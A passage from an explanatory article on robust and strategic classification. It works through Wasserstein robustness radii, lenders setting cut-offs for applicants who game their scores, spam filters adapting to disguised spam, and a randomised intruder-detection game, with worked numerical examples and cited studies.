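because moving inputs by the radius, on average, in the steepest direction raises the loss by the radius times the slope, and no other shift raises it more. *Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control for Virtual Power Plants* (2026) uses this formula, which it credits to Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, for uncertain electricity prices. It also holds for a linear classifier with the hinge loss if inputs can move anywhere and keep their labels. The slope is then the length of the weight vector. Robust training in this case is ordinary training with a penalty on large weights, something designers have long used to prevent overfitting.

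No such formula gives the exact worst case for neural networks. *Generative models for decision-making under distributional shift* (2026) proposes learning a map that moves the training data, with a penalty for distance, so that the push-forward of the original distribution under this map is the worst distribution. Applying the map to more data produces further examples of harmful but plausible inputs.

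### How large the ball should be

Xie and colleagues note that if the ball is too small, the test may fail on new data, and if it is too large, the test is too cautious to be useful. One approach is to make the ball large enough to contain the true distribution with high probability. According to *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026), Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn proved that a radius of order n^(−1/max(2, d)) is enough for n samples in d dimensions. In one or two dimensions, quadrupling the data halves the radius, but in high dimensions the radius shrinks as slowly as Kim and Kwon's bound for image datasets. Later work showed that a radius of order 1/√n is enough in any dimension for linear models and other structured problems.

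Xie and colleagues only require the balls around the two classes to contain some pair of distributions with the same best test as the true pair, even if the true distributions lie outside the balls. To get such a pair, it is enough to move each training input on the wrong side of the true boundary to the nearest training input of the class that belongs there. The radius still shrinks only like n^(−1/d), but it is smaller when the classes overlap less, because fewer training inputs are on the wrong side.

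All these radii go to zero as the sample grows, so they protect against sampling error but not against a change in the population. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* notes that most existing guarantees have this limitation. If the population has moved by a distance s, the radius of a ball around the old sample must cover both s and the sampling error. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for adversarial training. To resist a budget of ε on test data, a network typically has to be trained with a larger one, but too large a training budget can reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs.

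*Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) shows how to set the radius from past data. The centre of the ball can be a model's forecast of the next distribution instead of the old sample, and a second model predicts the radius. The ball should contain the true distribution as often as the designer wants, say 95% of the time. In any given circumstances, the smallest radius that achieves this is the 95% quantile of the distance between the forecast and the true distribution. Nobody knows this quantile exactly, so the paper corrects the predicted radius with held-out data, using split-conformal calibration. In the simplest version, the designer records the distance between forecast and outcome in 99 past periods and uses the 95th smallest as the radius. The ball then contains the true distribution 95% of the time if the next period comes from the same process as the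 earlier ones, but this method doesn't protect against a kind of shift that has never happened before.

Many designers instead try several radii and keep the one that does best on validation data. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) distinguishes a guarantee that holds for every distribution in the ball, whatever the radius, from a guarantee about how likely the ball is to contain the true distribution. The second requires a radius that is calibrated or comes from a statistical bound.

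### Are worst-case shifts too pessimistic?

A ball may be the wrong set to guard against even if its radius is right. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) argues that a ball describes the size of a shift but doesn't model how the shift arises. A large ball can include shifts that the data-generating process could never produce, while a smaller one may leave out shifts that matter.

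The bell curves show how much this can weaken the guarantee. Suppose the designer expects the inputs to drift by up to 1 and puts a Wasserstein ball of radius 1 around each class. The balls allow class 0 to move up by 1 and class 1 to move down by 1, which makes the classes identical, so no classifier can guarantee an error rate below 50% over these balls. But if the drift comes from a badly calibrated instrument, for example, both classes move in the same direction by the same amount, and the error rate of the old cut-off at 0 never exceeds 26.1%. The designer can get this guarantee by using a set that contains only drifts shared by both classes, even though it still allows drifts of up to 1.

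The objection is therefore weaker against Huber's model than against Wasserstein balls. Real bad data are rarely as harmful as the model allows. If the classifier gets half of the bad inputs right by luck, 5% contamination raises the error for the bell curves to 17.6% rather than 20.1%. But designing for the worst case sacrifices no accuracy with one reading and very little with ten.

A Wasserstein ball can include impossible shifts, so one remedy is to build the set only from shifts that could occur. Group DRO, a method by Sagawa and colleagues, considers only predefined groups in the data, such as hospitals or regions, and minimises the loss on the group where it is highest. However, it can miss a new group that differs from all the predefined ones.

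*Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) describes two alternatives to training for the strict worst case. Probabilistically robust learning, by Robey and colleagues, ignores a chosen fraction of the most harmful changes so that rare events don't dominate training. Distributionally favourable optimisation goes further and trains for the best distribution in the ball, assuming that the observed data are already worse than the truth. Ignoring the most harmful changes would be a mistake against an attacker, who would choose them. But there is no reason to expect those changes to be especially common in a shift that doesn't respond to the classifier, so ignoring them makes sense there if the designer has some idea of how often each change occurs.

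## Loan applicants who can raise their scores at a cost

Loan applicants who pay to raise their scores want to be approved rather than to cause errors, as an attacker does. The lender also wants to approve many of them, so it can recover accuracy that no designer can recover against an attacker.

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) gave the problem its standard form in *Strategic Classification*. The designer publishes a classifier. Each person then alters their features if a favourable decision is worth more to them than the alteration costs. The alteration does not change their label. The designer wants the classifier that is right most often after everyone has responded. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits first and the other responds.

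One of their examples is the number of books in a child's home, which predicts success at school. If a school used it for admissions, parents could buy books that nobody reads. Keeping the classifier secret is weak protection here too, and regulators sometimes require disclosure.

### Publishing 60 to enforce 50

Suppose applicants' true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and applicants repay exactly when their true score is at least 50. Approval is worth 1 to each applicant and each point added to their score costs 0.1, so no applicant will add more than 10 points.

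If the lender publishes a cut-off of 50, the profitable region runs from 40 to just below 50. Everyone in it moves up to 50 and gets a loan, but none of them will repay. If the lender publishes 60 instead, the profitable region runs from 50 to just below 60, and everyone in it is qualified. An applicant at 49 would have to pay 1.1 to get a loan worth 1, so the loans go to exactly the applicants whose true scores are 50 or more.

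| Published cut-off | True scores that get a loan | Error rate | Average cost of reaching the cut-off for qualified applicants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | from 40 | 10% | 0 |
| 55 | from 45 | 5% | 0.025 |
| 60 | from 50 | 0% | 0.1 |
| 65 | from 55 | 5% | 0.225 |

(An applicant exactly 10 points below the cut-off gains nothing by moving. The table assumes that such applicants move, while Hardt and colleagues assume that they stay put. With scores spread evenly, this makes no difference to the error rates.)

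With the cut-off at 60, nobody presents a score between 50 and 60, so a cut-off of 55 would classify the altered scores equally well. But if the lender published 55, a different group of applicants would alter their scores, and 5% of decisions would be wrong. As with the six points, a rule can be a Bayes classifier for the moved distributions without being the best rule to publish.

### The shift for several features

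*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) derives the shift for any linear rule with non-negative weights. The rule approves an applicant with features x when w·x is at least b. Raising feature j by one unit costs α_j, lowering it is free, and approval is worth β.

One unit of spending on feature j raises the score by w_j/α_j, so an applicant who alters anything alters the feature with the highest ratio. Nobody spends more than β, so the largest rise worth paying for is

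S = β · (largest w_j/α_j)

The profitable region contains the applicants whose scores are below b by at most S. If the lender publishes a threshold of b + S instead of b, exactly the applicants who originally scored at least b can profitably reach it. The decisions then match those of the original rule on unaltered features. With a single score, S is 1 · 1/0.1 = 10, as in the example.

Suppose a score gives 3 points for each year in the same job, 2 for each thousand in savings and 1 for each open account, and that each unit costs an applicant 1, 0.4 and 0.1 respectively. One unit of spending buys 3, 5 or 10 points, so applicants open accounts and the shift is 10. Accounts determine the shift, despite having the smallest weight, because they are the cheapest to change. Removing them from the score would reduce the shift to 5, and fewer qualified applicants would have to pay to pass, but the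 lender would lose any information the accounts provide about repayment.

Hardt and colleagues use a different family of costs, called separable costs. In the simplest case, every set of features has a price, and moving to another set costs the difference in price, or nothing if the new set is cheaper. Whatever rule the lender publishes, an applicant who wants approval moves to the cheapest features it accepts. A rule that accepts all features at or above that price would approve the same people, so the lender only needs to consider price thresholds. Given labelled examples, it can try each relevant threshold and keep the one with the fewest errors.

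*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) criticizes separable costs because they make moving between any two sets of features free in at least one direction. In the loan example, an applicant could offset the cost of opening new accounts by giving up years in a job. Shrivastava and colleagues' costs don't allow this offset, so the lender can keep the weights that best predict repayment. Hardt and colleagues prove that, for arbitrary costs, getting very close to the best possible accuracy is NP-hard, even if the designer knows everyone's label.

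### Why the shift fails against an attacker

Every applicant in the example can raise their score by up to 10 points and wants a higher score. Whether someone gets a loan therefore depends on the highest score they can reach, their true score plus 10. Adding 10 to every score keeps the applicants in the same order and leaves the total variation distance between the classes unchanged, so raising the cut-off by 10 restores the original accuracy.

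An attacker moves the classes towards each other. If an attacker could move every score by 10 in either direction, the lowest possible error would be 20%, whatever the cut-off, because unqualified applicants from 30 to 50 and qualified ones from 50 to 70 could all be moved to scores from 40 to 60. The difference between strategic agents and an attacker is larger still for the normal distributions N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1). When agents can raise their scores by up to 1, publishing a cut-off of 1 instead of 0 reduces the error from 26.1% to the Bayes error of 15.9%. An attacker who can move scores by up to 1 in either direction makes the classes identical and forces an error of 50%.

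*On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) notes that alterations hurt the designer only when unqualified people make them.

### Qualified applicants bear the cost

In the example, the lender's errors disappear only because qualified applicants with true scores between 50 and 60 pay for points they wouldn't otherwise need. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the social burden as the average cost that qualified people need to pay for approval. The last column of the table shows it for each cut-off.

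Any rule that is more accurate than the unshifted one after applicants respond also has a higher social burden. The proof assumes that features associated with a better chance of repayment cost more to reach, and that moving to worse ones is free. Every rule is then equivalent to a threshold on the chance of repayment. A threshold below the unshifted one can't be more accurate, because it only adds applicants who are unlikely to repay. The lender can therefore gain accuracy only by raising the threshold, which makes approval more expensive for qualified people.

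Milli and colleagues argue that the best choice is often between the two extremes. In the example, a cut-off of 55 removes half of the errors and imposes a quarter of the burden. It is also the lowest cut-off that is part of a Nash equilibrium. The applicants who move up to 55 have true scores from 45 to 55, so half of them are qualified and the lender has no reason to reject them. At a lower cut-off, most of those who move up are unqualified. Any cut-off from 55 to 60 can be part of an equilibrium, and the burden is highest at 60, the cut-off a lender would publish to minimise errors.

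The burden is also higher for a group whose qualified members have lower scores or face a higher cost per point, and under mild conditions the gap between groups widens as the cut-off rises. Milli and colleagues illustrate this with 301,536 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, so raising the cut-off increased the burden more for Black borrowers. The scores and repayments are real, but Milli and colleagues assumed a constant cost per point instead of measuring it, so the data support the direction of the effect but not its size.

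The way cost is measured can reverse which group looks worse off. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) counts only what qualified people actually spend. Suppose one group pays 0.1 per point, another pays 0.2, and the cut-off is 60. The social burden is 0.1 for the first group and 0.2 for the second, but the first group spends 0.1 on average and the second only 0.05. The second group spends less because its qualified members below 55 give up and don't get loans. The social burden still includes what those members would have had to spend to reach the cut-off.

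### When the alteration is a real improvement

An applicant who pays off debts to raise a score may become more likely to repay. Suppose that everyone who raises their score to 50 or more becomes a reliable borrower. The lender then makes no errors with a cut-off of either 50 or 60. At both cut-offs, a tenth of all applicants pay 0.5 on average. At 50, the applicants who pay become reliable borrowers, whereas at 60 they were reliable already. A lender that considers only the error rate has no reason to prefer 50, even though more people get loans there and all of them repay.

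Shrivastava and colleagues study the more general case in which a higher score raises the probability of repayment. For a single score, they prove that the best cut-off lies between the unshifted and fully shifted cut-offs, here between 50 and 60. A lender who doesn't know how much applicants improve can still use the fully shifted cut-off, which under their assumptions never has a higher error rate than the unshifted one.

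They also trained classifiers that allow for improvement. On census income data, their error was 6.4%, compared with 19.5% for a method that treats every alteration as cosmetic and 40.6% for a standard classifier. On another income dataset, the method that treats every alteration as cosmetic did slightly better, with an error of 15.5% against 15.8%. In all these tests, the outcomes after alteration were simulated from a model fitted to the original data.

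That model assumes that people who acquire a feature become like those who already had it. In the school example, it would imply that buying unread books improves a child's results. The calculation is therefore only as good as the evidence that changing a feature changes the outcome, and data on applicants who haven't changed their features can't provide that evidence by themselves.

### Applicants who don't respond as predicted

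The shift can backfire if applicants don't respond. If nobody alters anything, publishing 60 wrongly rejects everyone from 50 to 60, which is as many errors as publishing 50 causes when everyone responds. Suppose that only a share s of applicants, unrelated to their scores, alter whenever it pays. For a cut-off t between 50 and 60, the error rate in percentage points is

s · (60 − t) + (1 − s) · (t − 50)

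The lender should publish a cut-off of 60 if more than half of the applicants respond and 50 if fewer than half do. Milli and colleagues suggest raising the cut-off gradually, because people take time to learn how a rule works.

In *Beyond Rational Illusion*, Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) define over-defence as guarding against alterations that people don't make, and under-defence as expecting people to alter less than they do. They model responses with prospect theory, in which people weigh losses more heavily than gains, judge outcomes against a personal reference point and misjudge probabilities. In their experiments, losses count 2.25 times as much as gains by default. If applicants in the loan example felt costs this strongly and were otherwise rational, they would raise their scores by at most 4.4 points. The best cut-off would then be 54.4, and publishing a cut-off of 60 would give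 an error rate of 5.6%.

Lv and colleagues also describe people who raise their features further than necessary. With a simple cut-off, this does no harm by itself, since an applicant who passes at 65 would also have passed at 60. Under-defence causes errors only when unqualified people spend more on raising their scores than approval is worth to them, for example because they overestimate its value.

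On a credit dataset, a classifier built for rational applicants was 76.1% accurate when applicants were rational and 69.5% accurate when they were biased. Across six datasets, the drop ranged from 5.5 to 8.4 percentage points. A classifier built for biased applicants was 82.4% accurate on the credit data when applicants were biased. But Lv and colleagues simulated the applicants' responses using the same kinds of bias they designed this classifier for, an advantage it might not have with real applicants.

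### Unknown or unequal costs

A lender that misjudges the cost of a point shifts the cut-off by the wrong amount. If the lender assumes a point costs 0.1 but it actually costs 0.05, applicants will raise their scores by up to 20 points, and a cut-off of 60 again lets in everyone who starts at 40 or above. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on review spam using deliberately wrong cost estimates, and it still outperformed a standard classifier when there was even a small amount of gaming.

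If everyone has the same costs, the lender can estimate them from the altered scores, because the gap just below the cut-off is as wide as the number of points applicants can afford to add. This is harder when applicants have many features and can alter them in many ways. In Hutton and colleagues' model, applicants arrive one at a time, and the lender sees only their altered features and whether they were qualified. Their algorithm occasionally approves everyone, which removes the reason to alter features and so reveals the true ones. If one of n candidate rules makes no errors, the expected number of mistakes over T applicants grows at most like √(T · log n).

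This guarantee requires the lender to know which alterations are possible. Hutton and colleagues cite a result by Shao and colleagues that, without this knowledge, the worst-case number of mistakes grows in proportion to n.

Unequal costs are a problem even if the lender knows them, because they change the order of the applicants. Suppose that, at every level of true score, raising a score costs half of the applicants 0.1 per point and the other half 0.2. The right cut-off is 60 for the first half and 55 for the second. Any single cut-off from 55 to 60 gives an error rate of 2.5%, and no other single cut-off does better. At 55, all the errors are loans to unqualified applicants with low costs, and at 60, they are all rejections of qualified applicants with high costs. The lender could avoid both kinds of error with separate cut-offs, but only if it can tell the groups apart and is allowed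 to treat them differently.

Milli and colleagues mention concurrent work with a similar pattern. In that model, the best rule to publish wrongly rejects only disadvantaged people and wrongly accepts only advantaged ones, and subsidising the disadvantaged group's costs can make everyone worse off.

### Declining to decide

A lender can also send doubtful applications to a person for review. Alkarmi, Huang and Liu (2025), in *When In Doubt, Abstain*, study a decision-maker who keeps a fixed classifier but may decline to decide. Abstaining adds c to the decision-maker's loss, and a wrong decision adds 1. They prove that the best abstention policy never increases the loss, because never abstaining is one of the available policies.

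Their worked example carries over to the loan case. The lender keeps the cut-off at 50 but reviews every application with a score between 40 and 60. Applicants now need 60 for automatic approval, so those who start at 50 or above but below 60 pay to reach it. Those who start between 40 and 50 can't afford to, so the lender reviews their applications. The lender's loss falls from 10% to c · 10%, or 3% if c is 0.3.

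However, this comparison holds the classifier fixed. Raising the cut-off to 60 has the same effect on applicants and leaves no errors, without any reviews. Abstention is more useful when applicants' costs differ. In the example with two cost levels and a cut-off of 60, the wrongly rejected applicants present their true scores of 50 to 55, and nobody else presents a score in that range. Reviewing only these applications reduces the loss from 2.5% to c · 2.5%.

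Abstention can also increase how much people alter their features. In Alkarmi and colleagues' example, inputs range from −2 to 2, and those below 0 are unqualified. If people can move by up to 3 and reviews are cheap, the best policy is to decide only at the extremes. Fewer unqualified people then alter their features, but those who do must move further. The average distance across the whole population, counting only moves by unqualified people, rises from 0.5 to 0.625.

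## A spam filter against senders who pay to disguise messages

A lender can recover its accuracy by raising the cut-off because qualified applicants raise their scores too. A spam filter can't rely on this, since most legitimate senders don't rewrite their mail to suit the filter. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues worked out how a spammer should disguise messages to pass a standard filter and how the filter should then change.

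### The cheapest disguise

The standard filter at the time was naive Bayes. It estimates from old mail how often each word appears in spam and in ordinary mail, and treats the words of a message as independent within each class. The log-odds that a message is spam are then the sum of one term per word and a term for how common spam is. If "free" appears in 20% of spam and 2% of ordinary mail, it adds log 10 ≈ 2.3. A word that appears in 3% of spam and 5% of ordinary mail subtracts about 0.5.

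Dalvi and colleagues give the filter 1 point for every correct decision and −1 for letting spam through. If blocking an ordinary message scores −10, the filter should block only when the probability of spam is above 85%. If that mistake scores −1,000, the probability must be above 99.8%.

Every change to a message involves some loss for the spammer. Extra words, for instance, make the sales pitch less clear. The spammer looks for the set of changes that gets the message through with the smallest total loss, and makes them only if delivery is worth more than that loss.

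Suppose the filter blocks every message with log-odds above 0, each harmless word the spammer adds lowers the log-odds by 0.5 and costs 3, and delivery is worth 10. The spammer will add at most three words, which cost 9 and lower the log-odds by 1.5, because a fourth would bring the cost to 12. The profitable region therefore contains the spam with log-odds above 0 and up to 1.5. The spammer sends spam with log-odds above 1.5 unaltered, and the filter blocks it.

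The cheapest disguise is harder to find when words differ in price and effect. Suppose a sender has to lower a message's log-odds of being spam by 1.0. One word lowers them by 0.9 for a price of 3, and two others lower them by 0.5 each for a price of 2 each. The first word gives the most reduction for the money, but the sender would have to add a second word to reach 1.0, for a total of 5. The two weaker words together cost only 4. Finding the cheapest combination is a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. Dalvi and colleagues solve it approximately by rounding the log-odds to a grid and building up the cheapest disguise one word at a time.

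### The filter's answer

The filter can work out the same disguises as the spammer. Dalvi and colleagues therefore replace the distribution of spam by its push-forward under the spammer's best response:

probability of x′ in disguised spam = total probability of all original spam messages that the spammer sends as x′

The distribution of ordinary mail stays the same. The adapted filter is the Bayes classifier for these two distributions, with the same error costs as before.

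This invented example has 1,000 ordinary messages and 1,000 spam messages. Both kinds of error count equally, and for simplicity the filter uses only the log-odds that the original model gives each message.

| Log-odds | Ordinary mail | Spam as written | Spam as sent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 or less | 850 | 42 | 42 |
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 288 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 66 | 0 |
| 1 | 30 | 82 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 20 | 90 | 0 |
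| 2 or more | 10 | 670 | 670 |

Without disguises, the original filter misses 92 spam messages and blocks 100 ordinary ones, an error rate of 9.6%. The disguises let another 238 spam messages through, raising the error rate to 21.5%. The adapted filter blocks messages at 0, where spam is now almost six times as common as ordinary mail. It delivers messages from 0.5 to 1.5, because any spam that started there has moved. It misses 42 spam messages and blocks 60 ordinary ones, an error rate of 5.1%.

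The adapted filter makes fewer errors than the original filter made on undisguised messages, because the spammer's disguises have separated some of the spam from the ordinary mail it used to resemble. An attacker trying to cause errors would have avoided this, but the spammer only wants to get past the original filter.

The actual method works with whole messages, so the filter has to find the originals that could have been disguised as each one. It can rule out many of them because a spammer doesn't pay for unnecessary changes. Suppose removing a harmless word from a message raises its log-odds from −0.5 to 0. The original filter would still deliver it, so no spammer would have paid for that word. If removing the word instead raises the log-odds from 0 to 0.5, the filter would block the message, so the word may be part of a disguise. Dalvi and colleagues prove that if a message is the cheapest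 disguise for some original, it is also the cheapest disguise for every partly disguised version of that original. In practice they count only the originals that differ from the message by a single change, which gives a lower bound on the probability of disguised spam, and they report that this works well.

### What the filter has to know

The adapted filter requires the cost of every change and the value of delivery. In the example, if a harmless word costs 2 instead of 3, the spammer can also disguise messages with log-odds of 2. A fifth word would bring the cost to exactly 10, and Dalvi and colleagues assume that a spammer disguises a message only when the cost is strictly below the value of delivery. The filter also requires spam samples from before the disguises began, because it computes the push-forward from the original distribution. An archive of recent spam may already contain many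 disguised messages.

The model also assumes that the spammer knows the original filter's estimates for every word but doesn't know that the filter has adapted. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, call perfect knowledge of the classifier an unrealistic assumption. But they give efficient algorithms for reconstructing linear classifiers, which include naive Bayes with word-presence features, and show that the algorithms work on spam data. A spammer could therefore find out that the filter has changed.

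### The experiments

Dalvi and colleagues tested the method on two collections of email. Ling-Spam has 2,412 ordinary messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. Email-Data has 642 messages about conferences and jobs and 789 spam messages. Delivery was worth 20 to the spammer, and there were three kinds of attack:

- adding words at a price of 1 each, so up to 20 words
- adding words at a price of 0.1 per character, so up to 200 characters
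- replacing words with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, at a price of 1 each

The table shows the results on Ling-Spam when a blocked ordinary message costs 10 and a missed spam message costs 1.

| Attack | Spam missed, standard filter | Error cost, standard filter | Spam missed, adapted filter | Error cost, adapted filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 94 | 114 | (not reported) | (not reported) |
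| Added words | 481 | 501 | 93 | 93 |
| Added words, priced by length | 477 | 497 | 94 | 94 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 428 | 164 | 174 |

Twenty extra words were enough to get every spam message past the standard filter. The adapted filter caught about as much of the padded spam as the standard filter catches without an attack. It was less successful against synonyms, catching about two thirds of the spam.

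The standard filter blocked two ordinary messages in every row, while the adapted filter blocked one under the synonym attack and none under the others. Dalvi and colleagues give the same reason that applied in the invented example: a spammer rarely sends spam unaltered, so the filter can deliver some suspicious-looking messages. When a blocked ordinary message costs 1,000, avoiding that error matters more than catching spam. Under the added-words attack, the error cost falls from 1,481 to 164, and a single ordinary message accounts for 1,000 of that drop.

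These results show how much the filter gains when it predicts the spammer's behaviour exactly. The simulated spammer used the same prices and algorithm that the filter assumed, and always added the most harmless words first, which makes the disguises easy to recognise. A spammer who chose less obvious words would pay more per message but might get more of them through.

### When both sides keep adapting

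Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, object that each player in this model can adapt only once. In the invented example, the filter loses most of its gain when the spammer responds a second time. Spam with log-odds from 0.5 to 1.5 now gets through unaltered, and spam at 0 needs only one harmless word. Spam from 2 to 3 can also get through if the spammer lowers its log-odds to 1.5. At least 330 spam messages get through, and the error rate is at least 19.5%.

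Dalvi and colleagues had tried a repeated game themselves, in which the spammer added words to Ling-Spam messages. In each round, the spammer trained a naive Bayes model to imitate the current filter and attacked that model, and the filter then adapted. The adapted filter did better than plain naive Bayes in every round, but the two sides never reached fixed strategies. Words that the spammer added in one round became common in spam and stopped looking harmless, so the spammer dropped them until they looked harmless again. The filter's average score alternated between two values.

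The filter could instead commit to a stricter rule from the start, as the lender does. If it blocks everything above −1.5, senders can't afford to disguise spam that starts above 0 well enough to get it through. But it also blocks ordinary mail with log-odds above −1.5 and up to 0, whose senders don't change their messages in response. The best rule to commit to therefore has to balance the spam it stops against the ordinary mail it loses, and it may not be a shifted version of the old one.

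### Choosing the filter first

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, study a spam filter defined by a set of weights w. The filter gives each message a score, which is higher the more the message looks like spam. As in the loan case, the designer commits first, choosing the weights that do best once the senders have responded.

This problem can be solved only if the senders' response changes smoothly with the weights. Brückner and Scheffer therefore treat all senders, including those of ordinary mail, as one player who minimises a loss that rises with the score, plus ρ/2 times the squared distance moved. They also assume that a message can move to any point in the space of features, although a real message either contains a word or doesn't. The best response is then to move each message in the direction that lowers its score fastest.

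If the senders' loss is the score itself, every score falls by the same amount, ‖w‖²/ρ. This resembles the loan example, where everyone could raise their score by 10 points. A loss of log(1 + e^score) is more realistic because a sender whose message already has a low score has little to gain from changing it. The fall is then

‖w‖²/ρ · 1/(1 + e^(−new score))

With ‖w‖²/ρ = 2, a message's score falls by 1.8 if it starts at 4 and by 0.03 if it starts at −4. In an experiment with ρ = 4, senders in the model added or deleted about 32 words per spam message and 3 per ordinary message.

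The two models give different predictions for the most blatant spam. In Dalvi and colleagues' model, the spammer sends it unaltered because no disguise worth making would get it through. In Brückner and Scheffer's model, the sender changes these messages the most, because a lower score is a gain even if the filter still blocks the message. This assumption is hard to justify if the filter has a fixed cut-off, but it makes more sense if the sender is unsure where the cut-off is.

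Brückner and Scheffer tested their filters on four collections, some spanning several years, with about 480,000 messages in total. They trained each filter on 400 of the oldest messages and tested it on later mail in chronological order. They scored the filters by F-measure, which combines the share of spam caught with the share of blocked messages that are spam. Each row of the table compares the filter based on the log(1 + e^score) loss with another method over 80 batches of test mail and counts only statistically significant differences.

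| Compared with | Batches won | Batches lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Support vector machine | 69 | 6 |
| Logistic regression | 57 | 5 |
| Filter built for the most harmful response | 48 | 9 |
| Filter built for senders who move at the same time | 16 | 14 |

Preparing for senders who pursue their own interests worked better than preparing for the most harmful response. The order of moves made little difference. The filter for simultaneous moves did almost as well in direct comparison, and it beat logistic regression on 72 batches and lost on none. The game-based filters' advantage over the standard methods shrank as the training set grew, so a large email provider might gain less from them. On the collection that covered only a few months, they had no significant advantage over logistic regression.

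The senders in these collections had never seen the filters under test, so the experiment doesn't test whether senders would respond to these filters as predicted. It does show that the predicted responses are a useful guide to how spam changes over time. Dritsoula and colleagues also point out that Brückner and Scheffer restrict the filter to particular forms, such as a weighted sum. The equilibrium of Dritsoula and colleagues, in which the defender draws a threshold at random, allows any classifier.

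### How real senders adapt

The case study in *Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics* (2012) followed spam and ordinary mail over 30 months. In the one feature it plots, spam grew more like ordinary mail almost without interruption, whereas Dalvi and colleagues' simulated game went back and forth.

Real senders have also made it much easier to add harmless words by using text that a simple filter reads but the recipient can't see, such as white letters on a white background. In *Exploring Content Concealment in Email*, Betts, Biddle and colleagues (2024) found hidden text in 370 of 984 spam messages from 2003 to 2018. They sampled across years, message lengths and amounts of suspected hidden text, so this isn't the share in all spam. In 214 messages, the sender had added hidden passages, some of them copied from books or web pages. In 186, hidden characters broke up suspicious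 words. Only 23 had single hidden words inserted into sentences, and none of these dated from after 2011. Betts and colleagues suggest that this trick may work less well or take too much manual effort.

Hidden words don't spoil the sales pitch, so adding them costs the spammer almost nothing. If a harmless word in the example costs 0.3 instead of 3, the spammer can afford 33 of them and disguise spam with log-odds up to 16.5. Spammers still use the trick. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters seen in over a million* (2026) reports more than a million retail-themed phishing attacks since April that used such techniques, although Barracuda sells email security and so has a commercial interest in the threat.

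Senders also seem to test their messages against filters. Wang's *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (2025) reports that researchers from Columbia, the University of Chicago and Barracuda estimated that AI generated 51% of spam in April 2025. Most of these messages used the same tactics as human-written ones, such as urgency and pressure. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that senders appear to try out different wordings to see which get past defences and attract more clicks. Such testing is closer to the behaviour of Brückner and Scheffer's senders, who respond to the current filter, than to that of a spammer who never notices that the filter has adapted. But none of these studies measures what a change costs the sender, which both models need to predict the response.

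A filter can raise that cost by reading only the text that appears on the recipient's screen. Hidden words then no longer lower the score, so the spammer has to pay for visible ones again.

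## An intruder who weighs reward against detection

Dalvi and colleagues let the spammer and the filter adapt once each, and when the game was repeated, it never settled. Dritsoula and colleagues look for the point where such a game would settle, a Nash equilibrium. Their game has a defender, who decides which users of a system to flag, and an intruder, who can behave in any way and earns more from behaviour that looks more suspicious.

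### The payoffs

A user is an intruder with probability p. An intruder who chooses the behaviour v earns a reward R(v) and pays c_d if the defender flags v:

intruder's payoff = R(v) − c_d · (1 if the defender flags v, otherwise 0)

The intruder keeps the reward even after detection. Dritsoula and colleagues give the example of a malicious app that earns money before the app store removes it. The cost c_d is then the future income the app's developer loses.

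Normal users don't react to the classifier. Their behaviour follows a distribution P_N that both players know, and each false alarm costs the defender c_fa. The defender's average loss per user is

p · (intruder's payoff) + (1 − p) · c_fa · (share of normal users that the defender flags)

Detection lowers this loss by c_d because it prevents future harm of the same size. (The paper divides the loss by p, which doesn't affect anyone's choices.)

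Suppose users can make light, medium or heavy use of a server, and these levels of use are worth 1, 2 and 3 to an intruder. Among normal users, 60% are light users, 30% medium and 10% heavy. One user in five is an intruder. An intruder loses 2.5 if detected, and a false alarm carries a penalty of 1.

### Why no fixed rule is stable

If the intruder always chose the same behaviour, flagging it would prevent an expected loss of 0.2 · 2.5 = 0.5 per user. The false alarms would add an expected loss of 0.8 · 0.6 = 0.48 for light use, 0.24 for medium and 0.08 for heavy. All three are below 0.5, so the defender would flag only the behaviour the intruder chose.

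But a defender who flags only heavy use drives the intruder to medium use, which yields a reward of 2 instead of 0.5. The defender then flags only medium use, and the intruder goes back to heavy use. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so both players have to randomise.

### Two indifference conditions

A defender who flags a behaviour only some of the time must do equally well by flagging it and by letting it pass. Let α(v) be the probability that the intruder chooses v. The expected gain from detection must equal the expected cost of false alarms:

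p · α(v) · c_d = (1 − p) · P_N(v) · c_fa

In the example, this gives α(v) = 1.6 · P_N(v). The intruder therefore chooses heavy use 16% of the time and medium use 48%, in the same ratio as normal users. The formula would put light use at 96%, but only 36% is left. At that level, the defender would gain 0.18 per user by flagging light use and lose 0.48, so the defender never flags it.

The intruder must also be indifferent between the behaviours that they mix. If each pays G, and π(v) is the probability that the defender flags v, then

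π(v) = (R(v) − G) / c_d

The defender never flags light use, which gives the intruder a reward of 1, so G is 1. The defender must flag medium use with probability 1/2.5 = 0.4 and heavy use with probability 2/2.5 = 0.8.

| Behaviour | Reward | Normal users | Intruder | Chance of a flag | Intruder's average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light use | 1 | 60% | 36% | 0 | 1 |
| Medium use | 2 | 30% | 48% | 40% | 2 − 0.4 · 2.5 = 1 |
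| Heavy use | 3 | 10% | 16% | 80% | 3 − 0.8 · 2.5 = 1 |

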